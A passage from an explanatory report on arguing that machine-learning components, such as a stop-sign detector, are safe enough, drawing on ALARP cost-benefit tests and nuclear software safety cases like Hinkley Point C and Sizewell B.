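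Such a catalogue may be incomplete, so Schnitzer and colleagues expect users to add new concerns. For robustness, they also propose searching for conditions that nobody has listed. They leave the percentages and other thresholds to a team of experts, so a developer could meet every requirement because the team set the thresholds too low. They acknowledge that addressing every concern does not give an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm.

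AMLAS gives more guidance on how to write the argument. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. For each stage, it provides a pattern of claims that developers fill in with their own evidence. AMLAS starts from the hazards of the whole system, so developers can trace a requirement for the data back to an accident they want to prevent.

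A claim that a system is sufficiently safe is hard to assess because it leads to claims that the training data are sufficiently good and that the trained model is sufficiently correct, and these claims depend on each other. For example, whether 2,000 images of covered signs are enough depends on the model and the training method, so a reviewer cannot settle the claim about data separately. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, report that this problem was one reason for the 2021 proposal, which co-author Rasmus Adler had helped to write.

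The two-branch structure removes much of this problem, because the failure target defines what is sufficient for the component as a whole. But the value of a measure still depends on which others are in place. For example, collecting more images of covered signs may be well worth doing for a car with one camera, but hardly worth doing if the car also has a reliable map.

Developers can combine the three approaches. Schnitzer and colleagues assign each concern to a phase of the component's life, so developers can use the catalogue as a checklist within the five phases. They can then use the AMLAS patterns for the detailed claims. A reviewer would have three chances to notice an omission, although none of the approaches would reveal a problem unknown to the whole field.

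### The TRUMPF study of test data

Test data can have faults of their own, and a 2023 study by Jöckel and colleagues examined how to document the search for them. The team included researchers from Fraunhofer IESE and York and engineers from TRUMPF, a German machine maker. Their notebook framework for building safety arguments is called pyAC.

In pyAC, developers might claim that they dealt with incorrect labels in the test data. A measure is a way of supporting such a claim, such as searching for wrong labels. A "blueprint" gives step-by-step instructions and code for carrying out the measure. When a data scientist applies the blueprint, a notebook records the results, the versions of the model and data, and a written conclusion about what the results contribute to the claim. An outside assessor can then read the notebook and rerun the code.

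Jöckel and colleagues require test data to be new to the model, representative and correctly labelled. Their worked example checks the labels on images of traffic signs using confident learning, a statistical method that looks for likely labelling errors by comparing the labels with a model's predictions. If an image is labelled "yield" but the model predicts a stop sign with high confidence, a person checks the image and corrects the label if necessary.

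The study showed that the tool could produce such a record. Jöckel and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels they found or whether the corrections changed a failure estimate, so the study is not evidence that the check makes components safer.

They assign this search to the fault-avoidance argument. Developers can do this and still include label errors in the failure calculation, as Kläs and colleagues do. In the TRUMPF study, test data go through the same five phases as the component. Developers correct the errors they can when they analyse the data, then estimate how many remain and allow for those in the test result.

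The way developers search for wrong labels can bias the measured miss rate. Suppose the stop-sign developers recheck a label only when it differs from the component's output. They will correct labels that wrongly count against the component. But if somebody has labelled an image of a covered stop sign as "no sign" and the component also finds no sign, nobody will recheck the label. The measured miss rate would fall while misses like this one remained uncounted. Checking a random sample of all the labels would avoid this bias.

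### What current standards ask for

The main standard for AI in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It explains that AI has too many uses, and is changing too fast, for a standard to set detailed requirements for processes or products. Instead, developers have to write an assurance argument for their own project. The standard discusses the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and covers datasets from safety analysis and design to maintenance.

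According to Hawkins, developers have to justify their choice of AI technology, define measures sufficient to meet the safety requirements, and argue that these measures are effective in combination. They must report known weaknesses to the people responsible for the whole vehicle. They should also derive new requirements from weaknesses they discover in operation, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains.

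These requirements cover much of the fault-avoidance branch, but requiring "sufficient measures" is weaker than requiring all reasonably practicable ones. In Hawkins's summary, "where reasonably practicable" applies only to the safety analysis of the AI system's internal parts. A developer could therefore take sufficient measures and still leave an easy improvement unmade.

Werling and colleagues criticise the standard for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They say nobody has done this for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road, so they developed their own method. ISO has listed the standard for revision since February 2026.

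For other industries, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), classifies AI by how it is used and by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. The usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety function, to D, where it cannot affect one. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), for example, an AI system shows operators how leaking gas may spread, while a separate conventional system shuts the plant down. The AI system is at level D, so conventional safety measures are enough. The stop-sign component would be near A1.

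Committees are turning the report into a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its first part will contain requirements, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice. The second will give guidance, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, and the third will contain examples. The comment period on a draft of the third part ended in April 2026, but the specification was still under development in October.

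Locherer and colleagues say that the 2024 report requires a safety case, while Wolny and colleagues say that neither the report nor its successor considers safety cases. The report probably does not require one, since its stated purpose is to describe properties, risks and methods. Wolny and colleagues add that safety cases are rare among machine makers, so a company like TRUMPF would find few examples to follow in its own industry.

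### Which measures reduce failures?

Kläs and his co-authors conceded in 2021 that knowledge of which measures work was still immature, but said that data from operation could fill the gap over time. They thought their structure would also raise the question of which measures work for ordinary software, where developers often follow the measures in a standard without evidence of how well they work.

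Evidence for the effectiveness of AMLAS is still limited. Engineers have applied it to sepsis treatment advice, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts, which shows that people can use it in different fields, but Paterson and colleagues do not report that it led to fewer failures. They say that how to define precise safety metrics for machine learning and how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective remain open questions. Wolny and colleagues acknowledge that empirical evidence for the value of safety cases in general is weak, and note that suitable experiments are laborious and expensive.

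More is known about labelling errors. Schnitzer and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks can learn well despite random errors but are more likely to learn something wrong from systematic ones. For training data, a clear definition of a visible stop sign may therefore prevent more failures than a second labeller who catches occasional slips. Random errors still matter in test data because they can hide missed detections. Exactly how wrong labels affect a network remains an open problem.

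Schnitzer and colleagues propose an experiment that could measure how label accuracy affects a particular component. Developers train the same type of model twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately inaccurate ones, and compare the results on a separate, accurately labelled test set. Developers could study other measures the same way, for example by training the stop-sign component with and without the additional images of covered signs.

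Such an experiment can reveal large effects. If the extra images reduced the misses from 80 to 10 in 100,000, the reduction would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A reduction from 80 to 70 could easily be due to chance, and a developer might have to decide about many measures with effects that small. Developers would also have to repeat the training several times, because two models trained on the same data can differ.

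Operational data can show whether all the measures together worked on real roads, which an experiment cannot. But they seldom show which measure was responsible, since a new version usually contains several changes. They also arrive only after people have been exposed to the risk. Wolny and colleagues therefore suggest introducing such systems in steps, starting with a few units under human supervision, as robotaxi companies have done. Companies would add more units and reduce supervision only as field data confirmed the assumptions in the safety case.

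## When may developers stop looking for faults?

For ordinary software, developers can choose methods from the tables in a safety standard and stop looking for faults once they have applied them. Kläs and his co-authors thought in 2021 that nobody could yet write such tables for machine learning. For example, prescribing one type of model or a minimum number of passes through the training data for every application would make little sense.

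One proposed rule is that developers track how much each quality measure improves the component for its cost, and stop when the gain levels off. For example, in a random search for better training settings, developers train many versions of a model with different settings and compare them. They should continue as long as the model keeps improving by a reasonable amount.

### Effort and the chance of failure

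Kläs and his co-authors illustrate the rule with a curve. The horizontal axis is effort or cost, and the vertical axis is the uncertainty about whether the AI will fail. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. They mark three points on it:

- where the failure uncertainty has fallen to the target,
- where the gain per unit of cost has fallen to the lowest ratio that is still reasonable, and
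- where the failure uncertainty is so far below the target that a test can show it at the required confidence level.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the developers of the stop-sign component collect new training images in rounds that cost €50,000 each.

| Rounds completed | Total cost | Misses per 100,000 signs | Misses removed by the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 400 | – |
| 1 | €50,000 | 250 | 150 |
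| 2 | €100,000 | 180 | 70 |
| 3 | €150,000 | 130 | 50 |
| 4 | €200,000 | 105 | 25 |
| 5 | €250,000 | 95 | 10 |

The target of 0.002 allows 200 misses per 100,000 signs, so the component meets it after two rounds. But it would probably fail the test, which requires fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images. A component that averages 180 misses would pass about once in 100 attempts. After the third round, this component would pass about 19 times in 20.

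Whether the developers may stop there depends on how many misses a round must remove to justify its €50,000 cost. If it must remove at least 60, the third round isn't worth its cost, but the developers still need it to show that they have met the target. If 20 is enough, they also have to carry out the fourth round, although the component could already pass the test without it. Because the safety case has to support both claims, the developers must continue until they have met the target and no further round is worth its cost.

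In the first case, the company does not have to pay for the third round, because it can abandon the product or restrict its use instead. Kläs and his co-authors leave open whether a company should pursue a solution that costs more than is reasonably practicable, because that question does not directly concern safety.

Developers can also spend money on testing instead of training. To pass a test on 10,000 images, the component could miss no more than 5 (50 per 100,000), and none of the five rounds would bring its miss rate that low. With a million images, it could miss about 1,830 (183 per 100,000), and the version from the second round would have a good chance of passing.

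### When one method levels off

A flat curve may mean only that the developers have exhausted one method. In the earlier example, all 80 misses in 100,000 images involved partly covered signs. If the developers had only adjusted the training settings, the misses could have levelled off at 80 because the training images contained too few such signs. Retraining on a few thousand photographs of covered signs would still have cut the misses to 10 for €50,000.

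Kläs and his co-authors also state a broader principle that would have covered this case: developers must keep carrying out safety measures as long as any exist that improve safety for a reasonable investment. But the monitoring they recommend covers only measures already in use. An untried measure has no record of gains, so somebody has to think of it and estimate its benefit.

Most development work also doesn't follow such a smooth curve. A second camera brings no benefit until the company has paid for the hardware, the installation and the software that combines the two images, so developers who judged it by the gain from the first €50,000 would never start.

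Small gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. On a development set of 20,000 images, the fifth round in the table would reduce misses from about 21 to 19, so the curve might look flat while the component was still improving.

### How far may the cost exceed the benefit?

The rule also doesn't define a "reasonable" ratio, which Kläs and his co-authors say can vary with the state of technology and the business case for the product. A company could take this to mean that a measure has to pay for itself, but the gross disproportion test in British law requires more than that.

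ONR cites figures for that test from John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, who suggested them at the Sizewell B inquiry. For risks to workers, he suggested that a company should pay up to three times the benefit. For risks to the public, the figure was about twice the benefit where the risk is low and about ten times where it is higher.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safety measure would prevent 0.2 deaths on average over its lifetime, and the company values each prevented death at £2 million. The benefit is 0.2 × £2 million = £400,000. The company may refuse the measure if it costs more than £400,000 under a one-to-one comparison, more than £800,000 with a factor of 2, or more than £4 million with a factor of 10.

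| Cost of the measure | Cost divided by benefit | One-to-one | Factor of 2 (low public risk) | Factor of 10 (high public risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £600,000 | 1.5 | May refuse | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| £1.5 million | 3.75 | May refuse | May refuse | Must adopt |
| £5 million | 12.5 | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |

Under the one-to-one comparison, the company could refuse all three. Developers who follow the 2021 rule at that ratio could therefore stop well before they would be allowed to under the British test.

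HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal workplace injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, and the rest is financial costs such as lost production. Using this official value instead of £2 million raises the benefit to £452,800 but changes none of the nine answers in the table.

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, explains that such a figure values small changes in the risk of death, not a particular person's life. The measure in the example might reduce the risk for 100,000 people by two in a million each, in which case the £400,000 comes to £4 per person. For its own appraisals, the government takes the value of a prevented death from a Department for Transport data book.

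Companies should count only the additional cost of a measure. ONR accepts purchase, installation, training and lost profit as costs, but if a power station has to shut down for maintenance anyway, the company may count only the extra days of shutdown that the measure requires. Likewise, developers who retrain a component every month anyway could count only the cost of taking and labelling the photographs of covered signs, plus any extra computing.

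**Factors in other guidance.** HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular on sites with major accident hazards that HSE has since withdrawn, assumed that the factor rises with the risk. The factor would be at least 1 in the tolerable region, and 10 had been suggested as an upper value, but HSE said it was unclear how the factor should rise in between. UKOPA, the association of British pipeline operators, recommends a factor of 10 in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), unless a member company has already set its own. According to the same guide, Ireland's utilities regulator does not let a company refuse a measure at a factor below 2 and wants a robust justification for refusing one at a factor below 10.

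UKOPA works through an example with fictional figures. A pipeline in a suburb causes 0.000441 expected deaths a year. Laying protective slabs over it would reduce this to 0.0000768 and cost £3,125 a year, or £8.58 million per prevented death. UKOPA values a prevented death at £2.5 million, so the cost exceeds the benefit by a factor of 3.4. Extra patrols would cost £2,700 a year and have a factor of 4.1. Both factors are well below 10, so the operator has not yet made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. UKOPA lets the operator choose one measure or combine them.

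The operator cannot tell from the two factors whether it needs both measures. Once the slabs are in place, patrols can prevent at most the remaining 0.0000768 deaths a year. They would then cost at least £35 million per prevented death, a factor of 14, so the operator could refuse them. Developers of the stop-sign component face the same problem if they are considering both new training images and a digital map, because each prevents some of the same misses. They should calculate the benefit of each measure as if the other measures they intend to adopt were already in place.

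### What is another round of testing worth?

The saturation rule relies on past gains. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at HSE, propose a way to estimate in advance what further testing would be worth. Their example is a neural network used to find defects in X-ray images of welds.

They define model risk as the expected cost of acting on a model's outputs:

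model risk = sum over all situations s and outputs o of P(s) × P(o | s) × cost(o, s)

Here P(s) is the probability that a situation arises, such as a cracked weld, and P(o | s) is the probability that the model gives a particular output in that situation. A company can calculate the same figure for its existing practice and choose the cheaper option. This comparison is fair to new technology because it also counts the risks of existing practice.

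Di Francesco and colleagues tested the network on 246 images. It found no defect in 2 of 64 cracked welds, 7 of 45 porous welds (which contain gas bubbles) and none of 60 welds with lack of penetration, where the metal does not fill the joint. They compared three ways of using it. In the first, a human inspector checks every image for £350 and is assumed never to make a mistake. They call this assumption unrealistic but chose it as the hardest benchmark for the network. In the second, the network's classifications are used without a human check. In the third, the inspector checks only the images that the network classifies as showing a crack or lack of penetration.

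| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Network, then inspector for serious defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

These are expected costs per image, including repairs and later failures. The combined method is cheapest for sound welds because the inspector prevents unnecessary repairs. It does not catch defects that the network misses, because the inspector never sees images the network has classified as sound. If the three defects are equally common, the combined method is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5 percent of the welds are sound.

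The network costs more than the inspector for lack of penetration, even though it found all 60 cases, because the sample is small. Di Francesco and colleagues use a Bayesian method that starts with the equivalent of one extra observation for each of the four possible outputs, so they estimate the chance of a miss at 1 in 64. Under their assumptions, a failure costs about £97,500 on average, so this chance of a miss adds about £1,500 per weld. With 600 detections and no misses, the same calculation would add only about £160.

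More testing might therefore change the decision. To value that testing, Di Francesco and colleagues first find the cheapest method given what they know now. They then suppose that a perfect test reveals the network's true reliability, choose the cheapest method again, and average the saving over the test's possible results. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, the average saving is £5,107, which is the most that further testing could be worth. For sound welds it is zero, because no likely result would change the choice. Money for testing should go where the results could change a decision, which may not be where the uncertainty is greatest.

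Di Francesco and colleagues say that model risk has reached ALARP when further testing would cost more than it is worth. They weigh cost against benefit one to one, and their definition of ALARP leaves out "grossly". The £5,107 is also a financial benefit, not a safety benefit. They assume that the inspector never misses a defect, so further testing cannot make the welds safer than inspection already does. It can only show that the company could safely save the inspector's fee. The method would measure a gain in safety if it allowed for human error, which they say it can do.

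The method's main advantage for the fault-avoidance branch is that developers can estimate a test's value before running it, but only for the kinds of error they have included in the calculation. Even a perfect test of the network's reliability on these four kinds of weld would not help them find a fifth kind that nobody thought of.

### Why ONR does not accept a calculation alone

ONR tells its inspectors that cost-benefit analysis can support an ALARP argument but cannot be the only argument. Most ALARP demonstrations do not need a cost-benefit analysis. A company may not use one to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering, or to reject relevant good practice unless the alternative is at least as good.

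One of ONR's concerns is that many of the inputs are uncertain. Suppose the 0.2 prevented deaths in the example could really be from 0.1 to 0.3. At HSE's value for a prevented death, if the figure were 0.3 and the factor 10, the company would have to adopt the £5 million measure. If the figure were 0.1 and the factor 2, it could refuse even the £600,000 measure. HSE and ONR therefore recommend sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with different inputs to see whether the answer changes.

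In an example from UKOPA, slabs for a rural pipeline have a factor of 10.1, just above the limit of 10. Valuing a prevented death at £2.54 million instead of £2.5 million would be enough to bring the factor below the limit. UKOPA advises the operator to check that all its assumptions err on the side of safety before it refuses the slabs.

In machine learning, the benefit of a measure is often even less certain. For pipelines, UKOPA cites Irish guidance that uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to leave out a preventive measure. Taken literally, this would oblige developers to try every measure whose effect they did not know, so a small trial would usually be better. They could retrain the component on 500 photographs of covered signs, see how many fewer signs it misses, and then decide whether to pay for 5,000.

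A calculation also leaves out any measure that nobody has thought of, so a company has to explain both how it looked for further measures and what they would cost.

### What a useful record contains

British law does not require a separate document demonstrating ALARP, but ONR expects to see the evidence in writing, and a court would ask for it too. ONR wants companies to record their choice criteria, the reasons for their choice, and all the options they considered, including partial options and combinations. Companies should also consider how long each option takes, because a quick, simple measure can reduce the risk while they prepare a better one.

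The developers of the stop-sign component might keep a record like the one below. The figures are invented and cover ten years for the fleet of 100,000 cars in the earlier example. The developers value a severe injury the same as a death, at €2.5 million each, and use a factor of 10. They ignore minor injuries and damage, which a real record should include.

| Option | Cost | Severe injuries prevented | Cost divided by benefit | Decision |
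|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on photographs of covered signs | €50,000 | 2.1 | 0.01 | Adopt |
| Then collect images of other rare signs throughout Germany | €20 million | 0.15 | 53 | Refuse |
| Collect them only in the regions with the most misses | €600,000 | 0.05 | 4.8 | Adopt |
| Then add a second camera to every car | €10 million | 0.20 | 20 | Refuse for now |

The third row shows why partial options matter. The regional collection achieves a third of the benefit of the nationwide collection for 3 percent of the cost. The developers have good grounds to refuse the nationwide collection, but if they had recorded only that option, a reviewer might have concluded that nothing more was practicable.

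The developers should also write down why they chose a factor of 10, because with a factor of 2 they could have refused the regional collection. Companies can differ on such points even in an industry that has applied the test for decades. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, found that the rail industry tests inconsistently whether a measure is reasonably practicable.

A reason for refusing an improvement has to be specific enough for somebody else to check, such as "€10 million for 0.2 severe injuries, based on a supplier's price of €100 per camera" rather than "too expensive". Developers might also argue that an improvement is not worth making because a new version will soon replace the component. ONR may accept similar arguments about old nuclear plants if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away. Software often stays in use longer than its makers planned,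 so the developers would need a firm date for removing the old version from the cars.

Finally, developers need to set a date to review each measure they reject, since it can become practicable later. ONR and UKOPA both expect companies to repeat their assessments periodically, and UKOPA notes that new knowledge and new techniques might change the answer. Di Francesco and colleagues would also reopen the safety case when the developers retrain the model, or when monitoring or a change in the model's use undermines an assumption. In the example, the developers should reconsider the second camera when they design the next car, or earlier if its price falls to €50, because the cost would then be only ten times the benefit.

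## How do nuclear and other safety-critical industries combine the two kinds of evidence?

British nuclear inspectors asked for more than one kind of evidence about software thirty years before the Fraunhofer proposal. Sizewell B was the first reactor in Britain with a computerised primary safety system, as The Independent reported during its construction. In 1991, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament that inspectors would not let the operator use the software without an acceptable safety case. They wanted proof of "excellence of production", an independent assessment of the design and a comprehensive programme of tests. ONR now states these demands in ESS.27, one of the Safety Assessment Principles its inspectors apply to nuclear sites.

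### The two legs of ESS.27

ESS.27 covers safety systems whose reliability depends significantly on software. ONR considers these systems usually too complex for traditional reliability assessment, so it wants companies to base their case on two "legs".

One leg is production excellence, in which the company shows that the makers worked to a high standard from the first specification to the finished installation. The makers should avoid errors, find and remove any they make, and build the system to tolerate any that remain. ONR looks for current software standards, a modern quality management system and tests of every function. People who had no part in specifying or designing the system must check it against its specification before delivery.

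The other leg is independent confidence building. A team with no ties to the suppliers examines the finished software, how the makers produced it, and their own tests. Wherever reasonably practicable, the team should use different methods from the makers, since people who repeat a check with the same tool tend to miss the same errors. The team normally starts only when the makers have finished their own checks and repairs, because otherwise it might approve software that somebody later changes.

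Statistical testing, which uses random, realistic demands to estimate a failure probability, can belong to either leg of the argument. Manufacturers seldom do it, but if one has, the independent team must assess whether the tests were adequate and need not repeat them.

### What a company may claim

A company that offers no robust justification may claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no better than about 0.3 in its safety case, which means assuming that the system would fail almost one time in three. ESS.27 is the usual way to justify a better figure. ONR chose 0.3 so that claims of around 0.1, where the scale in IEC 61508 begins, clearly come under that principle.

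Companies cannot easily avoid this by combining several less reliable systems. Three systems with a pfd of 0.3 each would have a combined pfd of 0.027 if they failed independently. But ONR suspects that their software could fail together, so it wants the combined pfd claimed for such systems in one chain of events to be no lower than about 0.1. If a company needs to claim a lower figure, inspectors consider applying ESS.27 to each system.

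At the other end of the scale, ONR sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 for any single computer-based safety system. Within that limit, the figure a company may claim depends on the system's class, which reflects how important the system is to safety.

| Class of system | Level of IEC 61508 methods ONR first expects | Usual claim (pfd) | Best claim with a strong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (the strictest) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
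| 2 | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

If the makers' work has weaknesses, the company has to do extra work to compensate for them. Kuball (2024), who leads statistical testing at EDF Energy, gives examples for bought-in devices. The plant operator might review the developers' CVs, the manufacturer might test individual modules, or either might run statistical tests. The developers of a Chinese reactor design, the UK HPR1000, identified significant shortfalls in the production of its FirmSys control platform, and ONR accepted their programme of work to address them.

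Compensating work does not also count as independent confidence building, because that would use the same evidence twice. If a company makes up for poor development records with static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, the independent team can also use static analysis, but only with a different tool or another suitably different approach.

If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the company has to correct them, re-examine the whole production process to check whether the makers made similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. The developers of the stop-sign component could apply the same rule to labels. If an outside team found 40 wrong labels in a sample and most came from one labelling firm, the developers would have to correct the 40 and check that firm's other labels.

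A company that strengthens one kind of evidence may be able to provide less of the other, but both have to be sound. For example, if a company could not show how it wrote its software, passing every statistical test would not make up for that.

ONR tries to settle the methods with the company early, so that they stay fixed for the whole project. But if a new measure emerges that could significantly improve safety, the company has to consider whether adopting it is reasonably practicable.

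### Why the legs differ from the branches

ONR groups evidence into legs by who produces it, while the Fraunhofer structure groups it into two branches by the claim it supports. A single leg can therefore contain evidence for both branches.

| Evidence | ONR's leg | Branch it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Makers follow a strict software standard | Production excellence | Fault-avoidance |
| Outside team analyses the code | Independent confidence building | Fault-avoidance |
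| Random tests in proportion to real use | Either | Quantitative |
| Company explains why it could not reasonably do more | Both | Fault-avoidance |

Much of the independent checking is qualitative. If an outside team reads the code and finds no errors, that increases confidence in the software but doesn't give a failure rate. ONR wants companies to base the case for software mainly on such methods and use statistical tests in support. It cites the nuclear standard IEC 61513, which describes software reliability as "usually a qualitative measure".

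This can leave a numerical claim without numerical evidence. ONR says, for example, that a company might justify a pfd of 1 in 100 by rigorously applying all the level 1 methods in IEC 61508 and a selection of those for level 2. Habli and colleagues doubted this step from good process to low failure rate. The company could also avoid it here, because 459 tests without a failure would support the claim directly. ONR "highly" recommends statistical testing but does not always insist on it. The Fraunhofer structure is stricter, since developers have to support the failure figure separately from the account of their methods.

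Statistical tests can also help remove faults. Researchers at Bristol applied them to turret control software that engineers had already tested with standard techniques. According to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, the statistical tests found every fault the standard techniques had found, and some new ones. This was a single system, and the university reports the result to show the value of its research. But the result makes sense, because random tests can produce combinations of inputs that nobody thought to test.

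Other countries' regulators also refuse to rely on tests alone. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022), a common position of eleven regulators and technical organisations, calls for evidence about the development process, the product and staff competence. The task force says its positions continue to apply to artificial intelligence, including machine learning. The Fraunhofer structure has no separate branch for staff competence, although developers could present it in the fault-avoidance branch.

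### The UK EPR at Hinkley Point C

The EPR is a French reactor design. EDF and the reactor builder AREVA took a British version through the regulators' design assessment between 2008 and 2012, and EDF is now building it at Hinkley Point C. The reactor's protection system shuts it down automatically if something goes wrong.

EDF and AREVA at first claimed a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 100,000 for the protection system and 1 in 10,000 for its backup computer system. HSE, then the nuclear safety regulator, expected these figures to be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". It raised the matter in a formal regulatory issue, which Nuclear Engineering International dates to 16 April 2009. The claim for the protection system was ten times better than the normal limit, and supporting it would have required about 460,000 tests without a failure.

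The design also had a problem that testing each system separately could not solve. In a review of its influence on the EPR, ONR (2024) explains that all the control and safety systems ran on software and were closely connected, so a fault in one might disable another. The same company had originally developed both of the underlying technologies, so both might contain the same error. ONR and the Finnish and French regulators shared these concerns and published a joint statement asking for improvements.

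The designers, EDF and AREVA, added a third system built from electronic circuits without software. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this Non-Computerised Safety System takes over if the plant loses all its computerised functions. HSE reports that the designers also agreed to let the protection system send data to less important systems but not receive any from them, to add manual controls and displays of the highest class, and to reduce the reliability claims. ONR's *Issues Arising from RI02* lists the new claims.

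| System | Original claim (pfd) | Revised claim (pfd) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection system (software) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Safety automation system (software) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-Computerised Safety System | – | 1 in 1,000 |

If the systems failed independently, the figures in each column would multiply to 1 in a billion. So for any accident that all three systems can stop, the new system could make up for the entire reduction in the software claims. But ONR required EDF and AREVA to justify each figure and then show that the systems were independent, taking account of any sensors or other parts that more than one system used.

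EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), their pre-construction safety report, describes the planned work on both legs of the safety argument. For production excellence, it cites the protection system's simple design. The software runs in a fixed cycle, whatever is happening in the plant. Engineers draw diagrams from standard, pre-tested blocks, and a tool turns the diagrams into code, which avoids manual programming errors.

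For independent confidence building, they planned about a dozen activities, including

- an analysis with a tool called MALPAS, to compare what the code does with its specification,
- a check that the compiler had translated the code correctly into machine instructions, and
- 50,000 statistical tests on the final version.

If the software passed all 50,000 tests, the results would show with slightly more than 99 percent confidence that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 10,000. The engineering company Atkins later took on the MALPAS work. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* describes this work as the largest formal proof yet with that tool.

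EDF and AREVA planned less for the safety automation system, which had a claim of 1 in 100. They estimated that analysing all its software would take "many tens of man years", which they did not consider reasonably practicable. Instead, they proposed to review samples of the key software and run 500 tests based on realistic plant events. Passing them all would be just enough to support the claim at 99 percent confidence, provided the tests were representative. This is a good use of the two kinds of evidence, because the reduced claim could be tested directly with little effort when a full search for faults would have taken too much work.

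The most important discovery came from reviewing the design, long before anyone could test the final software. In March 2024, ONR (2024) inspected the arrangements in Erlangen, Germany, for functional tests, which check that the protection system does what its specification requires. The inspector was satisfied with the staff, procedures and records, and asked for minor improvements such as better tracking of reviewers' comments. This supports confidence in the test results, but the company needs the separate statistical tests to estimate the failure probability.

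In its review, ONR considers the hardwired system worthwhile. It has since had the added benefit that attackers cannot hack it, because it has no software. The change took substantial effort and required more building space and cooling. EDF and AREVA could have argued that the cost was grossly disproportionate, but never did. ONR was somewhat reassured by the Finnish reactor at Olkiluoto, whose design already included such a backup. At Flamanville in France, where the design was further advanced, the designers duplicated some safety functions in the two existing systems instead.

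The companies' silence is weak evidence that the cost was proportionate, because the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that companies often accept a measure when arguing with the regulator seems more trouble than complying. ONR was also judging its own decisions. Still, the case for a system without software was strong, since three regulators had identified the same weakness.

### Sizewell B and Darlington

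The EPR's designers had a precedent in Sizewell B, whose operator needed a combined probability of failure on demand of about 1 in 10 million. ONR gives the typical split as 1 in 1,000 for the computerised system and 1 in 10,000 for a simple hardware system. Sizewell B therefore relied more on its hardware, unlike the revised EPR design, which relies more on software.

Welbourne reports in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that even the modest claim for the software took 250 person-years of work for about 100,000 lines of code. People reviewed the documents and code, checked that the machine code matched the source code, and ran random tests that simulated changing plant conditions.

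A British Computer Society group still warned that some errors might remain, and its acting chairman, Brian Wichmann, questioned in The Independent whether anyone could rely on 100,000 lines of code. Roy White of the operator, Nuclear Electric, replied that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. The inspectors said they were already dealing with every safety issue the group had raised, according to Hansard (1993).

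White had a point, since a claim of 1 in 1,000 leaves room for some remaining faults. But his answer depended on the hardware system, which some of the government's nuclear safety advisers feared would not be a sufficient backup. Proving the software reliable would not have settled that worry.

At Darlington in Canada, the designers used two different computer systems and, as Welbourne understood it, claimed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 1 in 10,000 for each. The regulator asked for much more evidence when the work was well advanced. The extra work included about 10,000 successful random shutdown tests. Those tests would support the claimed pfd with only 63 percent confidence. At 99 percent confidence, they would show a pfd below about 1 in 2,200. The rest of the case had to come from analysing the code and the requirements.

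### Numbers for hardware, methods for software

The split in IEC 61508 between numerical failure targets for hardware and development methods for software is common outside nuclear power. The car standard ISO 26262 and the rules for civil aircraft make the same split.

| Rules | Strictest numerical target | What they require for software |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | pfd below 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour | Methods from tables, for levels 1 to 4 |
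| ISO 26262 | 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | Methods from tables, for levels A to D |
| Civil aviation | 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C, for levels A to E |

In ISO 26262, as in IEC 61508, the target covers only random hardware failures. ISO 26262 also recommends methods, and the strength of each recommendation depends on the level. For example, it recommends a very thorough measure of test coverage most strongly at level D. The aviation target applies to a failure of the aircraft's systems, such as a loss of control. Engineers calculate the probability of such a failure from the equipment's failure rates, without a rate for the software.

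The ATLAS consortium reviewed 52 documents for ONR from nuclear power and other industries. It found that the American aviation regulator mainly wants to trace each requirement through the design and code to a test. It quotes an American nuclear report that contrasts this with "evaluating risk based on the delivered software itself". Of the other industries in the review, only spaceflight had a probabilistic approach as advanced as the nuclear industry's.

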